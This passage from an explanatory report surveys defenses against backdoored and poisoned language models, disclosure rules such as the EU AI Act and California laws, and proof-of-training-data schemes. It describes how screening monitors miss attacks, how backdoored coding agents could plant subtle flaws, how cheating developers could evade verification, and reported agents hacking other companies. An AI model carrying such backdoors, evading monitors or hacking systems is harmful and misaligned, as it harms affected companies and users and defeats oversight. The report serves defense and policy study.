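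These checks also work for closed models, because the company controls its own computers even if it can't see the model's weights. If a screening program catches 90 percent of malicious commands, it has a 90 percent chance of blocking the first one and alerting the company, which can then stop the agent. The company also has a record of what the agent had just read, which probably includes the trigger. An investigator can use that record to reproduce the problem and train against it.

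Strict rules make agents less useful, however, and people who have to approve hundreds of harmless commands a day will probably stop reading them carefully. Screening programs can also miss an attack that looks like part of the agent's task, as they mostly did in Boisvert and colleagues' tests. If the screening model was built from the same poisoned base model as the agent, it may have the same backdoor.

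Action checks also don't stop a chatbot from giving false medical advice. A coding agent could add a subtle security flaw to a program without running any suspicious commands, and only a careful code review would catch it. Hu and colleagues consider it especially worrying that poisoned pretraining data might produce an agent that tailors such flaws to each program, though they did not test this.

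### What each level of access allows

A developer can use all of these methods on its own model, whether or not it publishes anything. Outsiders have fewer options:

| Method | Queries only | Downloaded weights | Weights and training data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter the data or compare snapshots | No | No | Yes | Has to catch almost all the poison |
| Reconstruct the trigger with a scanner | Poor results so far | Yes | Yes | Tested mostly on fixed triggers added by fine-tuning |
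| Compare embeddings with a related model | No | Yes | Yes | Needs a closely related model |
| Monitor internal activity with probes | No | Yes | Yes | Reacts only while the trigger is present |
| Run ordinary tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tests seldom include a rare trigger |
| Train the backdoor away | Only through a fine-tuning service | Yes | Yes | Works on some backdoors but not others |
| Delete the poison and retrain | No | No | Yes, given enough computing power | Cost, and the poison has to be found first |
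| Correct answers without detecting the backdoor | Yes, for simple functions | Yes, for simple functions | Yes, for simple functions | No known version for language |
| Check an agent's actions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Misses false answers and subtly flawed code |

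## What must developers disclose, and who may check it?

Most methods of finding poison need the weights or the training data, and outsiders seldom have both. Governments can make developers publish more, or give inspectors the right to look at what stays private. But lawmakers wrote most of the current rules to deal with copyright, dangerous abilities or trade, so they do little to address poisoning.

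### The European summary of training data

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers who put a new general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training data. The summary must cover every stage from pretraining to post-training, and the requirement applies to both open and closed models. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

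The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form developers must fill in. They report the amount of text as one of three ranges. The middle range, from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, would cover both the smallest and largest Olmicro models. Developers must name any public dataset that makes up more than 3 percent of the public data of its type. They must also list the top 10 percent of the web domains they crawled, ranked by how much content they took from each, though small companies can list fewer. For licensed data, developers only have to say whether they have any and whether it is text, images or something else, and they don't have to reveal the exact mix of their training data.

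A summary like this would probably not expose the "brindlewick" pages, because a prankster's small website would not make the top 10 percent. If the prankster had posted comments on a popular site, the list might include that site but would not show the comments. The form also treats Common Crawl as a public dataset, so a developer that uses it has to name it but does not have to list the websites inside. Bulk propaganda is easier to spot, since a Pravda domain could appear on the list if the developer had crawled enough of it directly.

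Developers must also name in their summaries any general-purpose model they modified, and any on the market that generated synthetic training data for them. These entries could help people trace a problem. A company worried about subliminal learning, for example, could check whether the synthetic data came from a model with the same base as its own. But someone who fine-tunes a model only has to describe the data they added, so a customer may have to follow a chain of summaries back to the original developer.

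*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only four published summaries as of January 2026, plus a similar document from Microsoft. It found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The EU had not yet begun enforcement. The summary for the fully open Apertus models scored highest, with 93 percent for transparency and 97 percent for usefulness, while Microsoft's document on Phi-4 scored 33 and 25 percent. These scores measure how well developers filled in the form, so even a perfect score would not mean that the data was clean.

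### The exemption for open-source models

The AI Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation for regulators and to give information to companies that build on their models. The documentation must explain where the training data came from and how the developer cleaned it. Developers are exempt from both duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. They must still publish the summary and have a copyright policy.

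The exemption does not depend on publishing the training data, so a company can release its weights, keep its data secret, and avoid writing the document from which regulators would learn the most about that data. Regulators may then be entitled to less information about its model than about a closed competitor's.

Developers lose the exemption if their model poses "systemic risk", meaning that it is capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The law presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of the number of calculations is

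6 × parameters × training tokens

For the largest Olmicro model, this gives about 8 × 10²², less than a hundredth of the threshold. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵. Developers of models above the threshold, whether open or closed, must test their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

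### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules. It can demand information, ask for access to a model to evaluate it, require a developer to reduce risks, and have a model restricted or withdrawn, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. But it can't recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened a confidential whistleblower channel, which an employee could use to report tampering.

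Inspectors with access to a closed model's weights could run the scanners and probes that its customers can't. But the Commission has said that the AI Office will not check whether a developer used particular works in training. The unit that evaluates models also had only 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation to have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

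An early test of the office's powers concerns escaped agents rather than training data. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other companies, and that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act applied.

### American state laws

Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. They must describe the sources, the approximate number of data points, the dates of collection and any cleaning. They must also say whether the data includes copyrighted works, personal information or synthetic text. The law has no exemption for open-source models and covers anyone who substantially modifies a model, including by fine-tuning it. But developers don't have to list the domains they crawled, so a Californian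 summary could reveal even less about poisoning than a European one.

California's SB 53, also in force since January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Like the AI Act's rules on systemic risk, these duties apply whether or not the developer publishes the weights. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes by insiders or outsiders. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Unauthorised modification of a model's weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or injury, so a company that caught an employee planting a backdoor might not have to report it.

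New York's RAISE Act will require similar frameworks from January 2027 and will give developers only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. These audits are more likely to reveal poisoning if the auditors examine the data and weights as well as the company's written procedures.

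### US federal policy on open weights

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The agency applied the marginal-risk test and found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against set thresholds, and restrict access if the risks became serious enough.

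In January 2025 the Biden administration issued export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not on open weights. The Trump administration announced in May that it was withdrawing the rule. The NTIA had cautiously tolerated open models, but the new administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, encouraged them, partly so that American ones would become the world's standard. It let developers decide whether to release a model. The plan also told CAISI to examine foreign rivals' models for backdoors and other malicious behaviour, which makes it one of the few policies to address the risk of manipulated models directly.

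The government has since become more involved in releases. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

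Testing before release matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them afterwards. Officials' chances of finding a backdoor depend on whether they can examine the weights and training data or can only chat with the model. In early November the Trump administration was refusing to release information about the AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

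### China's draft export controls

In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access to them through websites, apps or APIs. The draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

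The draft therefore treats a closed service more leniently than a new open release of the same restricted model. If the licences proved slow or hard to get, some Chinese developers might stop publishing their best weights, and foreign researchers would be unable to inspect them. The controls limit which technology may leave China, so they would reveal little about a model's training data.

### Between publishing everything and publishing nothing

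Developers can release a model in stages. In 2019 OpenAI published four versions of GPT-2, from the smallest to the largest, over nine months while it watched for misuse. Casper and colleagues describe a similar approach, in which a developer first gives people partial access to notice unexpected uses and change its safeguards before publishing the weights. This should help with faults that appear in ordinary use, but it would help less with faults that only appear after a rare trigger, unless the developer also let outsiders scan the weights before their release.

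Vetted researchers could examine the weights and data on the developer's computers without taking copies. The *Singapore Consensus*, by Bengio and colleagues, calls for giving independent third parties secure access. Outside testers usually depend on the developer's goodwill, but a law could let someone else choose them. EU law already lets national regulators decide which researchers may see certain private data from very large social media platforms.

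In a confidential audit, the auditor sees everything and publishes only the conclusions. This suits data that a developer cannot legally share, such as medical records. An auditor could search the data for suspicious phrases, compare successive crawls and then check the model for any triggers it found. But a dishonest developer could hand over a clean dataset and claim to have trained the model on it.

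### Proving what a model learned from

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed proof-of-training-data, a way to catch developers who lie about their training data. The developer gives a trusted verifier the training data, the code and settings, and checkpoints saved throughout training. The verifier then tests whether that data could have produced those checkpoints.

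The developer has to prepare before training starts. It computes a hash of every document, *H*(*d*₁), *H*(*d*₂) and so on, then joins these hashes to a random number *r* and hashes the result:

*s* = *H*(*H*(*d*₁), *H*(*d*₂), …, *r*)

The number *s* determines the model's random starting weights and the order in which it is trained on the documents. Changing one letter of one document produces a different *s*, and so a completely different order. This stops a developer from finishing a model and then inventing a dataset to fit it.

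After training, the verifier works through these checks:

1. It confirms that the last checkpoint is the model in question.
2. It recalculates *s* from the data and checks the starting weights and the order of the documents.
3. It samples about 1 percent of the documents from each stretch between checkpoints and tests whether the model had just learned from them.
4. It looks for sudden jumps in the model's error or in how far the weights moved.
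5. It retrains any suspicious stretches, plus a few chosen at random, and compares the resulting weights with the developer's. The match doesn't have to be exact, because hardware introduces small differences.

The third check relies on a habit of language models that Choi and colleagues discovered. A model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on, and the advantage then fades. For a document *d* and a checkpoint *W*, they measure

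*M*(*d*, *W*) = average error on held-out text − error on *d*

If the developer reported the data truthfully, *M* should typically jump at the first checkpoint after the model saw the document. If too many documents show no jump, the developer may have skipped them. In tests on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, this check could detect when as little as 5 percent of a stretch of training data had been skipped.

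The check takes about 1.3 percent as much computing as the original training. Measuring a model's error on a document takes about a third as much computing as training on it, and the verifier makes four sets of measurements for each stretch, each on a 1 percent sample (4 × 0.01 × ⅓). Retraining takes more, since repeating just one of the GPT-2 run's 18 stretches adds almost 6 percent. The verifier also needs hardware that can reproduce parts of the run, which would be a serious obstacle with a model the size of Kimi K3.

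The developer also has to trust the verifier with its most valuable secrets. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world.

### What a cheating developer could still hide

The third check misses secret additions because the verifier can test only documents it knows about. When Choi and colleagues simulated a developer secretly adding computer code equal to 5 percent of one stretch, the weights moved unusually far during that stretch, and retraining it exposed the difference. But a backdoor can take much less text. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment contained 420,000 tokens, less than the GPT-2 model processed in a single training step and under 0.1 percent of a stretch. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect additions this small.

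A dishonest developer could also remove some declared text when it adds the secret text, so that the weights move about as far as expected. It could make a small edit directly to the weights, much as Mithril did with PoisonGPT, or secretly use a lower learning rate to disguise a large change. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of that data during training and nobody can hash it beforehand, so a developer could honestly prove what went into pretraining and then tamper with the model in post-training.

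Cryptography could in principle close these gaps while keeping the data secret. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer commits to a dataset and weights, proves that training on the dataset produced the weights, and later answers auditors' questions about them. But *OVIG* (2026) concludes that such proofs are still too computationally intensive and difficult for routine training of large models. One of the faster systems takes up to a second for each update of a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to model size, each update of a model with 10 billion parameters could take about a quarter of an hour, and training takes many thousands of updates.

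### A cheaper proof

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) offers a compromise. Its software records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update and links the records so that nobody can alter one later without breaking the chain. It also replays a random 1 percent of the updates to check that the declared data and method produced the recorded changes. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the software increased training time by at most 19 percent and memory use by at most 11 percent.

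In their tests, the method detected secret additions far more reliably than Choi and colleagues' did. A simple calculation shows why spreading the poison out is risky for a cheat. If *k* updates contain secret text and each has a 1 percent chance of a replay, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.99*ᵏ*

If a verifier replays a random 1 percent of updates, the chance of catching at least one of 250 poisoned documents spread across 250 different updates is about 92 percent. Putting all 250 in one update would reduce that chance to 1 percent, but Souly and colleagues found that crowding poisoned examples into a batch makes each one less effective. The verifier can also replay more updates, though this takes more computation.

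The practical version assumes that the developer can't forge or modify the part of the checking software that runs, in disguised form, on the developer's own computers. A skilled company with a strong motive might manage to do so. Liu and Sharma have also tested the system only on models with up to about 2 billion parameters.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can check its weights against the final fingerprint. Customers of a closed service would need an auditor to confirm that the certified model is the one answering their questions.

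Like a signature, a valid proof doesn't mean that the data is clean. But if someone later discovered the "brindlewick" trigger, an investigator could use the proof to check whether the teapot pages were in the training data, and an insider who had planted them could not delete them from the record undetected.
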